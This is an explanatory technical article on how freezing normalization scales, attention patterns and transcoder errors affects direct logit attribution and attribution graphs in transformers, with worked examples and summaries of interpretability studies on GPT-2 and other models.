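# Frozen attention patterns and normalization scales in attribution graphs and direct logit attribution

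## Attribution in a transformer and the three quantities held fixed

A language model reads a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. Attribution divides one of those logits among the things that contributed to it, such as attention heads and prompt tokens. One common method, direct logit attribution (DLA), splits the logit among the components whose outputs add up to the model's last internal vector. Another, the attribution graph, goes further back and traces chains of intermediate steps from the prompt tokens to the logit.

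In both methods, the shares add up because the analyst freezes some quantities, treating them as constants even though the model computed them from the prompt. DLA freezes one normalization scale. Attribution graphs freeze all the normalization scales, all the attention patterns, and the errors of a trained network that stands in for part of the model. A component gets no credit for effects it has by changing a frozen quantity, and this causes most of the methods' problems.

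### The parts of a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector kept at each token position. This vector has a few hundred coordinates in small models and more than ten thousand in the largest. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output back in, so the final vector at a position is the sum of the embedding and all the layers' outputs at that position.

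Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part. The attention part consists of heads that work in parallel, and each head moves information between positions. To do so it computes a query vector from the current position $i$ and a key vector from every position $j$ up to and including $i$. The dot products of query and keys, after a softmax, give a set of positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern. The head then averages the contents of the positions with those weights:

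$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j\right)$$

Here $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$ and the $W$s are learned matrices (the formula omits a constant scaling factor inside the softmax). The query and key matrices form the query-key (QK) circuit, which determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices form the output-value (OV) circuit, which determines what the head copies from there.

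The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as GeLU to each resulting number (called a neuron), and multiplies the results by a second matrix.

Neither part reads the raw stream. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, models since GPT-2 normalize the stream before each part reads it, and they normalize it once more before computing the logits. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm:

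$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{s} + \beta, \qquad s = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_k (x_k-\mu)^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the $d$ coordinates, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm drops the mean and the bias:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_k x_k^2 + \epsilon}$$

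According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), most open-weight language models released after 2023 use RMSNorm, including the Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In both formulas, $s$ is the normalization scale, which grows with the length of the vector, so long and short streams have about the same size after normalization. The last matrix, the unembedding, has one row per token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalized stream.

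### Why the shares do not add up unaided

An additive attribution assigns each component a number so that the numbers sum to the output. For a linear function, we can get these numbers by applying the function to each component's output separately. Removing a component then lowers the output by exactly its number, so its attribution equals its causal effect.

When a model multiplies the outputs of two components, no attribution can both sum to the result and match the effect of removing each component. Suppose one component supplies a 3, another supplies a 4, and the model multiplies them to get 12. Removing either one drops the output to 0, so each has an effect of 12, and the two effects sum to 24. If the 3 is held constant, the output becomes linear in the other factor. The full 12 is then attributed to the component that supplies the 4, and nothing to the component that supplies the 3.

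An attention head multiplies attention weights by values, and it computes both from the residual stream. The idea of holding the attention weights fixed goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), who worked with toy transformers of at most two layers and no MLPs. They observed that which token a head moves information from is separable from what information it moves. They proposed a thought experiment of running the model once, recording every attention pattern, and then running it again with the recorded patterns in place of fresh ones. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. Why a head attended where it did becomes a separate question about the QK circuit.

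With $A_{ij}$ constant, a head's output is a sum of fixed matrices applied to the stream. The stream is itself a sum, so we can expand the head's output into a sum of separate contributions. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) used this expansion on a small transformer that plays legal moves in the board game Othello, and traced each head's output to contributions from earlier layers at every earlier move.

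Normalization is a quotient, and every component sits in both the numerator and the denominator. Most of the operation is harmless all the same. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear map, as Elhage and colleagues point out, because it only deletes one direction of the vector space, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are fixed too. Only the division by $s$ is nonlinear. If $s$ keeps the value it had on the prompt, the whole step is linear apart from a constant, and the logit splits into one term per component. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write this out for a model with RMSNorm. In simplified notation, with $c_k$ for the output of component $k$, $r$ for their sum, and $w$ for the token's unembedding row with $\gamma$ multiplied in:

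$$\text{logit} = \frac{w \cdot r}{s} = \sum_k \frac{w \cdot c_k}{s}$$

The strengths of paths through different sets of layers are hard to compare, because each normalization has its own scale, which reweights all the paths that run through it. Elhage and colleagues mention this drawback in passing.

Freezing doesn't change the model's output on the original prompt. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) recorded the means and denominators of every LayerNorm in GPT-2 small and replayed them in an otherwise untouched run, and the logits matched the originals to within 0.001. The frozen and real models differ only when someone removes or alters a component. An exact sum therefore doesn't show whether the individual shares predict the effect of removing a component.

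In code, freezing is usually a stop-gradient, which treats a value as a constant when computing derivatives. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) applies it to normalization terms, attention computations and MLP nonlinearities. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds attribution graphs for an image generator with attention frozen at its cached probabilities, and states that such a graph explains where information flows through attention but not why the model attends where it does.

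### MLP layers and the error term

Elhage and colleagues concluded that the GeLU prevents one from linearizing through an MLP as one can through attention. As a partial workaround, He and colleagues used the fact that GeLU and similar functions have the form $z \cdot \sigma(z)$ and held $\sigma(z)$ constant, which makes the layer linear in its inputs. They called the result an "approximate" direct contribution. I consider the approximation serious only in that the constant factor encodes whether the neuron switched on, which is a large part of what a neuron computes.

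Neurons are also awkward units because many of them respond to several different things. One proposed explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions.

Attribution graphs replace each MLP with a transcoder, a sparse network trained to reproduce the MLP's output from its input. Most of its units, called features, are inactive on any given token, and people can often recognize what the active ones respond to. Each feature computes a linear function of the residual stream, applies a threshold, and writes fixed vectors back in proportion to its activation. The threshold is nonlinear, but it sits inside a node of the graph. If attention patterns and normalization scales are frozen, the feature's input before the threshold is a sum of contributions from earlier features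 and tokens. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes transcoder features as bridging over the MLP nonlinearities. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which one feature can write to several later layers.

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer research model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy prompts, where the original model was more than 80% confident. To get an exact match on a particular prompt, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction as a constant. This constant, called the error node, is the third frozen quantity. The resulting model, with transcoders, error nodes, frozen attention patterns and frozen normalization scales, is specific to one prompt and is called the local replacement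 model. The edges of an attribution graph are linear effects inside this model. An error node has edges to later nodes but none from earlier ones, although the real error would change if anything upstream of it changed.

### Frozen attribution, direct effect and total effect

Three different numbers can describe what a component with output $c$ did for a logit.

A component's frozen attribution is its share $w \cdot c / s$, or the corresponding edge in a graph. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), which presents a similar linear graph, describes such a number as contribution "under the realized computation" and treats causal effect separately.

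The direct effect is the change in the logit when one removes $c$ from the stream just before the final normalization and computes a new scale $s'$ from what is left. Nothing else in the model changes. Counting the effect as the old logit minus the new one, so that a helpful component gets a positive number, gives

$$\text{direct effect} = \frac{s}{s'}\cdot\text{share} \;-\; \left(\frac{s}{s'}-1\right)\cdot\text{logit}$$

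which rearranges a formula from Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. If the removal leaves the scale alone, then $s' = s$ and the direct effect equals the share. If the scale shrinks, everything that remains in the stream grows, and the second term can outweigh the first, because the full logit is usually much larger than any one share.

The total effect is the change from removing $c$ where the component wrote it and rerunning the rest of the model. Later heads then compute new attention patterns, later MLPs compute new outputs, and every downstream normalization gets a new scale.

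Papers use these names inconsistently. McGrath and colleagues define the direct effect by holding every other variable, including the scale, at its original value, and Rushing and Nanda use the same definition. Their "direct effect" is the frozen share, so comparing figures across papers requires checking which quantity each one reports.

A frozen attribution can disagree with the effect of removal in three ways. It can give zero credit for a real effect (a missed effect), credit where removal changes nothing (credit without difference), or credit of the wrong sign (reversed sign). A stream with two coordinates can produce all three. Suppose the final stream is (7, 7), followed by RMSNorm and an unembedding row that reads only the first coordinate. The scale is then 7 and the logit is 1. The table shows the results of removing each of three possible components, one at a time.

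| Component's output | Stream without it | New scale | New logit | Frozen share | Direct effect | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 6) | (7, 1) | 5 | 1.4 | 0 | −0.4 | missed effect |
| (3.5, 3.5) | (3.5, 3.5) | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | credit without difference |
| (3.5, 6.5) | (3.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 | −0.4 | reversed sign |

Trained models show the same disagreements. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) deleted four selected coordinates from the inputs of attention layers in a 340-million-parameter model. On SWDE, an information-extraction benchmark, the score fell from 30.47% to 2.34% when the normalization denominator adjusted to the deletion. It fell only to 29.69% when the denominator kept its earlier value, so a frozen scale would have hidden nearly the whole effect. SWDE was the extreme case. Averaged over four tasks, the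 score fell from 28.91% to 4.49% with the adjusted denominator and to 15.23% with the frozen one, so the content of those coordinates mattered as well.

Freezing attention patterns also causes attribution graphs to miss some effects. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after a second "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the attribution graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". In the known mechanism for such repetition, a head attends to "Sally" because the word before it matches the current one. The first "Aunt" therefore affected the output through the attention pattern, and the graph omits this effect because the pattern is held fixed.

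When a component gets credit for a logit but removing it makes no difference, the cause is often compensation by later layers. In what McGrath and colleagues call erasure, a later component cancels part of what an earlier one wrote, so removing the earlier component also removes the cancellation. In self-repair, a later component increases its own output to offset the loss. They measured both in a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts and found that in the middle layers these responses restored roughly 70% of the lost logit. Complete compensation is therefore the extreme case. More commonly, a component gets credit several times larger than the effect of removing it.

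Rushing and Nanda found a reversed sign in Pythia-160M, a small open model in which attention and MLP run in parallel. A head in its last layer has nothing downstream except the final LayerNorm, so its direct and total effects coincide. Setting the head's output to zero sometimes raised the logit of the correct token even though the head's share was positive. Across several models, they estimate that the LayerNorm scale alone makes up for about 30% of a head's share on the 2% of tokens where that share was highest. They regard the figure as a rough indication because they had to cap the ratio between 0 and 100% to get a usable average.

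This depends partly on what replaces the removed output. For another last-layer head of Pythia-160M, again on its highest-share tokens, replacing the output with zeros shrank the scale on every token, while replacing it with the head's output from an unrelated text shrank it on 90.66%.

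## Computing direct logit attribution with a fixed normalization scale

DLA requires only a single run of the model, and the difference between each share and the corresponding direct effect can be calculated with an exact formula.

### The procedure

To attribute a token's logit at a given position:

1. Run the model on the prompt. Save every component's output at that position, along with the final residual stream $r$ and the final normalization scale $s$.
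2. Multiply the learned weights $\gamma$ of the final normalization into the token's unembedding row. The result is the target direction $u$. Set aside the terms that involve no component: the dot product of the original row with $\beta$, and the unembedding bias if the model has one.
3. Subtract from each component's output the mean of its own coordinates. Skip this step if the model uses RMSNorm.
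4. Divide each output by the saved $s$.
5. Take the dot product of each result with $u$. To explain a difference between two tokens, use the difference of their two directions instead.
6. Add up the shares and the terms set aside in step 2, and compare the total with the model's actual logit.

He and colleagues describe holding the standard deviation constant as a widely used trick, and it is still in use. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) uses $\gamma$ and a fixed standard deviation for each token in this way, on models trained to do two copying tasks.

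Step 2 is easy to miss because software often does it in the background. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for an open-source interpretability library, loads GPT-2 small with an option that folds $\gamma$ into the unembedding matrix before the analysis. The library's attribution function relies on this folding, because it centres each component and divides by the saved scale but never multiplies by $\gamma$ (source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py*, 2026). Calling the function on a model loaded without folding gives shares for the wrong direction.

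The TransformerLens documentation, *transformer_lens.ActivationCache*, warns against normalizing each component separately in step 4, because the scale belongs to the whole stream. Separate normalization would give every component the same length, however little it wrote. For example, if the stream is (3, 4) and the logit is the first coordinate after dividing by the stream's length, the logit is 0.6. Normalizing the parts (3, 0) and (0, 4) separately gives contributions of 1 and 0, which sum to 1 instead of 0.6. The library offers recomputed scales as an option for the logit lens, a different technique that converts the whole stream at an intermediate layer into a provisional prediction.

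### Choosing the target and checking the sum

Adding the same constant to all logits leaves a model's probabilities unchanged, so a component's contribution to one logit may include an amount that doesn't affect the prediction. The constant cancels in the difference between two tokens' logits. The tutorial uses prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", where the model should prefer "Mary" to "John". On eight such prompts, the right name's logit exceeds the wrong one's by 3.552 on average, which makes the right name more than 30 times as probable. The difference also cancels the contribution of any component that only establishes that a name should come next. This helps when studying how the model picks between the names, but it leaves out why the model produces a name at all. TransformerLens calls the choice of tokens "both important and difficult" and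 suggests also looking at a component's effect on the whole vocabulary.

The bias terms from step 2 can be large enough to matter. In GPT-2 small, $\beta$ alone raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", whatever the prompt. In the tutorial's first pair of prompts, the right name's logit exceeds the wrong name's by 3.337 when "Mary" is right, so the components' shares must sum to about 4.3. When "John" is right, the difference is 3.202 and the shares must sum to about 2.2. Omitting the bias would therefore leave a discrepancy of about 1 on each prompt. The two discrepancies have opposite signs and cancel in the average over the pair, because the tutorial uses each pair of names in both roles.

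When the contributions don't sum to the logit, the cause is usually a missing or double-counted term. The embeddings need their own entries, and so does each attention layer's bias vector when attention is split into heads, because the bias belongs to no head. MLP biases need separate entries only if the analyst splits MLPs into neurons, since a whole MLP output already includes them. If the list is complete, the contributions should match the logit up to rounding error, and a larger mismatch points to a mistake in the list of terms, although *Pretraining Curricula* describes its contributions as approximately reconstructing the logit.

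### The gap between a share and the direct effect

Write $s(x)$ for the scale that the final normalization computes from a vector $x$. Removing a component $c$ just before that normalization changes the logit from $u\cdot r/s(r)$ to $u\cdot(r-c)/s(r-c)$. The bias terms are the same before and after, so they drop out. Adding and subtracting $u\cdot(r-c)/s(r)$ splits the change in two:

$$\text{direct effect} = \underbrace{\frac{u\cdot c}{s(r)}}_{\text{DLA share}} + \underbrace{u\cdot(r-c)\left(\frac{1}{s(r)}-\frac{1}{s(r-c)}\right)}_{\text{scale term}}$$

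This is the direct effect from the previous section, rearranged so that the DLA share is a separate term. DLA drops the scale term, which multiplies what the rest of the stream contributes to the target by the change in one over the scale. A component's share can therefore be very inaccurate because of what other components wrote to the stream.

Removing a component usually shrinks the scale. The scale grows only if the component points against the rest of the stream strongly enough, that is, if $2\,c\cdot(r-c) < -|c|^2$. If the scale shrinks and the rest of the stream favours the target, the scale term is negative and DLA overstates the component's effect.

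Three small cases show how large the scale term can be. With the scale fixed, the attribution misses an effect in the first case, credits a component that makes no difference to the logit in the second, and has the wrong sign in the third. For simplicity, let the scale be the length of the vector (RMSNorm's scale differs from it only by a constant factor and the tiny $\epsilon$), and let $u = (1, 0)$, so that only the first coordinate counts towards the logit.

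| Final vector $r$ | Component $c$ | DLA share | Scale term | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (0, 4) | 0 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| (3, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0 |
| (3, 4) | (1, 3) | 0.20 | −0.49 | −0.29 |

The component (0, 4) has no share, so its whole effect comes from the scale term. For (1, 0), which points the same way as the stream, the scale term cancels the share exactly. The component (1, 3) writes three times as much outside the target direction as along it, so removing it lowers the logit by 0.2 directly and raises it by 0.49 through the scale.

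Dividing all the shares by the same number doesn't change their order. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), which scores attention heads by their direct path to the answer, notes that ignoring the final rescaling inflates magnitudes but preserves the ranking of heads within one generation step. Ranking by direct effect can still give a different order, because the scale is recomputed after each removal. For example, (3, 4) can be split into (2, 0), (1, 3) and (0, 1). The shares are 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which sum to the logit of 0.6. The direct effects are 0.36, −0.29 and −0.11, which sum to −0.04, and (1, 3) ranks last instead of second.

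For a component that is small compared with the stream, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{direct effect} \approx \text{share} - \text{logit}\times\frac{c\cdot r}{|r|^2}$$

where the logit excludes the bias terms and, in a LayerNorm model, $c$ and $r$ are already centred. The fraction measures how much of the stream's length the component supplies, and these fractions sum to one over all components. The shares sum to the logit, and so do the amounts subtracted from them, so these approximate direct effects sum to zero. That sounds odd, but it follows from what normalization does: shrinking all the components by the same small percentage leaves the normalized stream, and therefore the logit, exactly as it was. DLA can only hand out the whole logit in shares because it ignores this.

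A second reason to prefer logit differences is that the approximation error is smaller for a difference than for a single logit when the two logits are close. On one of the tutorial's prompts, the logits of "Mary" and "John" are 18.09 and 15.35, a difference of 2.74. Ignoring biases, if a component supplies 2% of the stream's length, the approximation overstates its contribution to the "Mary" logit by about 0.36 and its contribution to the difference by about 0.05. The error in the difference is larger when the two logits are far apart, and a component that supplies a large part of the stream's length needs the exact formula.

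### How large the gap is in GPT-2 small

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared DLA with the direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 small. They used 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from a filtered version of the Pile text dataset, with the logit of the correct next token as the target. They divided the average absolute difference between DLA and the direct effect by the average absolute direct effect.

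| Model | Average error of DLA | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 49.07% | 29.92–66.10% |
| GPT-2 small after ordinary fine-tuning | 57.85% | 38.52–74.52% |
| GPT-2 small fine-tuned without LayerNorm | 0.00% | 0.00–0.00% |

In the last model, Baroni and colleagues replaced each scale with a fixed average during fine-tuning. The zero follows from the algebra, because the scale term vanishes when the scale is constant, but it is still a useful check on the code. The ordinary fine-tuned model is a control and shows that further training alone does not close the gap. The intervals of the first two models overlap too much for me to conclude that fine-tuning widened the gap.

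The 49% error is a ratio of two averages, so it doesn't give the error in each head's share. A minority of heads or tokens with large errors could account for much of it. The measure uses absolute differences, so it also doesn't show how often DLA overstates a head's effect, understates it, or gets its sign wrong. Baroni and colleagues chose this measure because they found no consistent proportion between the error and the direct effect across samples. That rules out a simple fix such as multiplying all shares by a correction factor. They also measured the error on a single logit, where it is often larger than on a difference between token logits.

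In an earlier study of the same model, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) reached a more reassuring conclusion. They prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model should continue with a two-digit number above 32, and it mostly does. To measure a component's contribution, they multiplied its output by the unembedding matrix and plotted the result for each possible end year against each start year. They were concerned that the final LayerNorm might distort these plots, so they repeated the analysis using direct effects, with the normalization applied as usual.

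They ran this check on neurons in MLP 10, the second-to-last MLP layer, which has 3,072 of them. For the three most important neurons, and for the ten most important combined, the two methods gave the same patterns over years and differed only in magnitude. They report that their results for whole MLPs and attention heads also hold when the method is changed.

Both findings can be right. The magnitudes are off in both studies, but Hanna and colleagues asked whether a component favours the years after the start year over the years before it, which depends on the pattern across years. Baroni and colleagues measured only magnitude. Some of the difference in magnitude in the greater-than study also comes from units, because its plots omit the division by the scale that DLA includes.

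The interventions also differed, and I suspect this matters most. Baroni and colleagues deleted each head's whole output. Hanna and colleagues replaced a neuron's output with what it produces when the start year ends in "01", and sent the replacement only along the direct path to the logits. Two sentences that differ in one number probably produce outputs of similar size, so the swap should barely change the scale. In support of this, Hanna and colleagues found that patching the ten neurons together gave the same overall result as patching them one at a time and adding the effects. A large change of scale would have made the two results differ, as it does in the (3, 4) example above.

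The two studies also selected components differently. Hanna and colleagues examined neurons chosen for their strong influence on the task, while Baroni and colleagues averaged over all 144 heads on ordinary text. Many of those heads presumably write little towards the correct token, and for them the scale term can easily exceed the share.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* also estimates how much of an effect depends on the normalization scale, again in GPT-2 small. When researchers disable the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, certain backup heads become more important. The paper measured this growth in importance with all LayerNorm denominators free to change, and again with them held at their original values. With the denominators frozen, the known backups kept 81% of their growth (0.062 instead of 0.076), so about a fifth of it depended on normalization. Freezing also made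 the backups easier to identify by their growth. A score for how well growth separates them from other heads rose from 0.941 to 0.983, where 1 is perfect. Researchers can therefore freeze the scale as a deliberate experimental control when they want to study what heads write rather than the overall change in the logit.

These results support using DLA to find components that favour one token over another and to describe the pattern of what they favour, but not reading a share as the amount by which the logit would fall. The direct effect is that amount along the direct path. The saved run already contains $r$ and every $c$, so computing the direct effect takes only a subtraction, a new scale and a dot product for each component, with no further run of the model. I would routinely report it next to the share. Where the two differ greatly, the component may be acting mainly through the scale,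 as some neurons in the last MLP do.

### When a later head erases what an earlier one wrote

Some shares are misleading for reasons unrelated to the scale. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) studied a four-layer model called GELU-4L, in which later heads delete the output of an earlier head, L0H2 (layer 0, head 2, counting from zero).

Janiak and colleagues tracked how much of L0H2's output $b$ was still present in the stream $a$ at later points, using the ratio $a\cdot b/|b|^2$. The ratio was about 1 after the head wrote its output and stayed there through layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the direction opposite to L0H2's output, and together they removed about 91% of it in the median case. To test whether these heads were responding to L0H2, the researchers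 subtracted its output from what the heads read through their value matrices. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on reading L0H2's output.

DLA lists the writing and the erasing as two separate contributions. At each position in 30 samples of training text, Janiak and colleagues computed L0H2's contribution to the logit difference between the model's top two predictions, and the contribution from the part of the erasing heads' output that came from L0H2. The two were strongly anti-correlated (r = −0.70), and on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution. Suppose a head adds 2 to a logit and later heads subtract 1.8 by erasing its output. DLA shows two large opposing contributions, but removing the first head's output would lower the logit by only 0.2, because the later heads would have nothing to erase. This ignores any effect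 through other components that read the output before it was erased.

They then built prompts on which L0H2 looks important. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom". DLA attributes part of the preference for "bottom" over "top" to L0H2. The researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, and its share hardly changed, so the head's output happens to favour "bottom" even when the text isn't about cupboards. The same held on three further prompts, where the predicted tokens were "State", "Church" and a double underscore in Python code. For comparison, they repeated the replacement on four other heads with the highest shares on these prompts, and those shares changed drastically.

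Recomputing the final scale would not correct this, because the output of L0H2 and its negative cancel in the final stream whatever the scale is. Computing the direct effect removes L0H2's output but leaves the erasing heads' output in place, so it still treats the two as independent. Only the total effect includes the later heads' response. McGrath and colleagues observed the same kind of response in a much larger model, but the detailed evidence here concerns one head in one small model, and Janiak and colleagues say it is an open question how general the behavior is.

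They recommend testing many prompts with different correct answers, so that accidental alignments average out, and adding activation patching, which replaces a component's output and reruns everything after it. Based on their own calculation, one could also work out, for a suspected pair, which part of the later heads' output comes from the earlier head, and add that part's share to the earlier head's share. The sum is closer to the earlier head's net contribution.

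Erasure is one of several ways later layers can make a component's share differ from its total effect. *Logit-Contribution Scoring* lists others. A later head may amplify what an earlier one wrote, so the direct score is too low. An earlier head's output may also point towards the answer only after an MLP has transformed it, in which case the direct score misses the head completely.

This can make DLA nearly useless for ranking heads across a whole model. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) measured the exact effect of patching each of 1,600 heads at ten decisions about a single document, and found correlations with DLA between −0.11 and 0.07. DLA put two last-layer heads in the right order, with scores of 0.33 and 0.20 against exact effects of 0.63 and 0.31. But a head nine layers earlier had a DLA score of only 0.05, against an exact effect of 0.27. A low DLA score is therefore weak evidence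 that an early or middle head doesn't matter.

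## Finding components that act by changing the normalization scale

A component can have a low DLA score but a large effect on the logits even in the last layer, where no later head or MLP uses its output. It does this by increasing the norm of the residual stream. The final normalization then divides by a larger scale, and all the logits shrink together.

### How a longer stream flattens the output

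Suppose a model with no biases has a vocabulary of only three tokens, with logits of 5, 2.5 and 0. The softmax gives probabilities of 92%, 7.5% and 0.6%. A neuron then adds a vector that is three quarters as long as the residual stream and at right angles to both the stream and every unembedding row. By Pythagoras, the stream becomes 1.25 times as long. Normalization therefore divides the logits by 1.25, giving 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become 87%, 12% and 1.6%.

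The tokens keep their order, but the distribution is flatter. Entropy, the usual measure of flatness, is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. Here it rises from 0.30 to 0.44. The neuron's DLA share is zero for all three tokens, so DLA does not capture this effect.

The added vector must be long to raise the scale much. One a tenth as long as the stream, again at right angles to it, raises the scale by only 0.5%. A single neuron with a large effect on the scale should therefore have unusually large output weights, which is how researchers first noticed such neurons.

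### Entropy neurons

Katz and Belinkov found neurons in GPT-2 models with large output weights but little apparent influence on the logits, and guessed that they add a constant bias to the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues found them independently, showed that increasing their activations changed the output's entropy more than increasing other neurons' activations did, and named them entropy neurons. The large weights were puzzling because training usually includes weight decay, which penalizes large weights, so weights that stay large are probably useful for something.

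Stolfo, Wu and colleagues worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). They looked for candidates in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small by computing the cosine similarity between each neuron's output vector and every row of the unembedding, then taking the variance of those similarities over the vocabulary. A low variance means that the neuron changes all tokens' logits by about the same amount, and a uniform shift in the logits doesn't change the softmax output. They selected six neurons with low variance and large weights.

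They then replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the absolute change in the model's loss (the negative log of the probability it gives to the true next token). They did this on 25,600 tokens of web text, once with the final scale recomputed and once with it frozen. Like McGrath and colleagues, they call the frozen-scale change the "direct effect". The two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for the entropy neurons, where the direct effect was sometimes only a small fraction of the effect with the scale recomputed.

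GPT-2 small can have such neurons because its unembedding barely responds to some directions in the residual stream. A singular value decomposition ranks the stream's 768 directions by how strongly the unembedding responds to them. Stolfo and colleagues found that the response drops close to zero at around the 755th direction, which leaves about a dozen that hardly affect any logit. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these directions.

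The same pattern appears in other model families, with varying strength. Stolfo and colleagues found that freezing the scale removes about 80% of an entropy neuron's effect in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. They suspect that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, encourages models to leave directions unread. In support of this, a version of Pythia-160M trained with dropout had lower singular values than one trained without it, especially among the ten or so smallest.

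Entropy neurons seem to limit the loss from confident mistakes. The strongest one in GPT-2 small, neuron 2378 of layer 11, slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is correct and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. It is especially active on repeated text, where the model assigns very high probability to its predicted next token. Stolfo and colleagues fed the model the same 100 tokens twice in a row. During the second copy, they capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first copy, which lowered entropy by up to 70%. On natural text with repeated six-token phrases, a similar cap lowered it by up to 20%.

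They also traced part of what drives this neuron. Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated text, as in the "Aunt Sally" example. When the researchers forced the main induction head to attend only to the first token, the neuron's average activation on repeated text fell from about 9 to about 4. Yet for most of the entropy neurons that become more active on repeated text, the induction heads' direct contribution to the neuron's input was often negative. Components between the heads and the neuron probably make the overall effect positive. An attribution that uses only direct contributions would therefore misjudge the head's effect on the neuron and also miss the neuron's effect on the output.

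Some neurons change the model's confidence without changing the normalization scale. Token frequency neurons, as Stolfo and colleagues call them, raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. This moves the output distribution towards or away from the overall token frequencies. Direct logit attribution can detect these neurons because they affect the logits directly.

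### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

If entropy neurons act through the scale, they should stop working in a model whose scale is constant. Baroni and colleagues could check this in the GPT-2 models they had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, the same models in which DLA's 49% error disappeared.

Replacing every scale with a constant at once breaks the model beyond repair, so the researchers removed the normalizations in stages. They started with those before the MLPs, going from the first layer to the last. They then split each normalization before attention into one copy for queries and keys and another for values, and removed the query-key copies before the value copies. They removed the final normalization last. Each constant was the average scale at the moment of removal. In GPT-2 small, they removed one normalization every two or three training steps, finished at step 104, and continued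 training to step 300, for a total of roughly 157 million tokens. An extra penalty on differences in the final stream's standard deviation across positions made training more stable.

The loss rose only slightly. The table compares the models without LayerNorm to controls given the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning, using held-out text from OpenWebText, the fine-tuning dataset.

| Model | Loss with LayerNorm | Loss without | Increase |
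|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

On the filtered Pile, the models without LayerNorm were 0.03 to 0.10 worse than the best version with LayerNorm. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap.

Averages can hide rare failures, though. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, against 2.4 for the original, although the median was almost unchanged. Three of the 10,000 sequences caused the increase. They contained characters, such as tabs, that never occur in the fine-tuning data, and the loss on single tokens reached hundreds of thousands or more. Normalization prevents such losses by fixing the length of the vector that the unembedding is applied to, which bounds every logit.

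Baroni and colleagues then tested the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 medium by setting them to their average activations. In the original model, disabling all three lowered the entropy by more than 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, neither changed. The neurons there still had large weights and a low variance over the vocabulary, so weights alone can't show that an entropy neuron has an effect. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened these neurons but did not disable them.

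The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 medium, the average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose to 0.034. The paper gives the original model's error as 0.0019, but with a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020, so the intended figure is almost certainly 0.019. That would mean the error nearly doubled.

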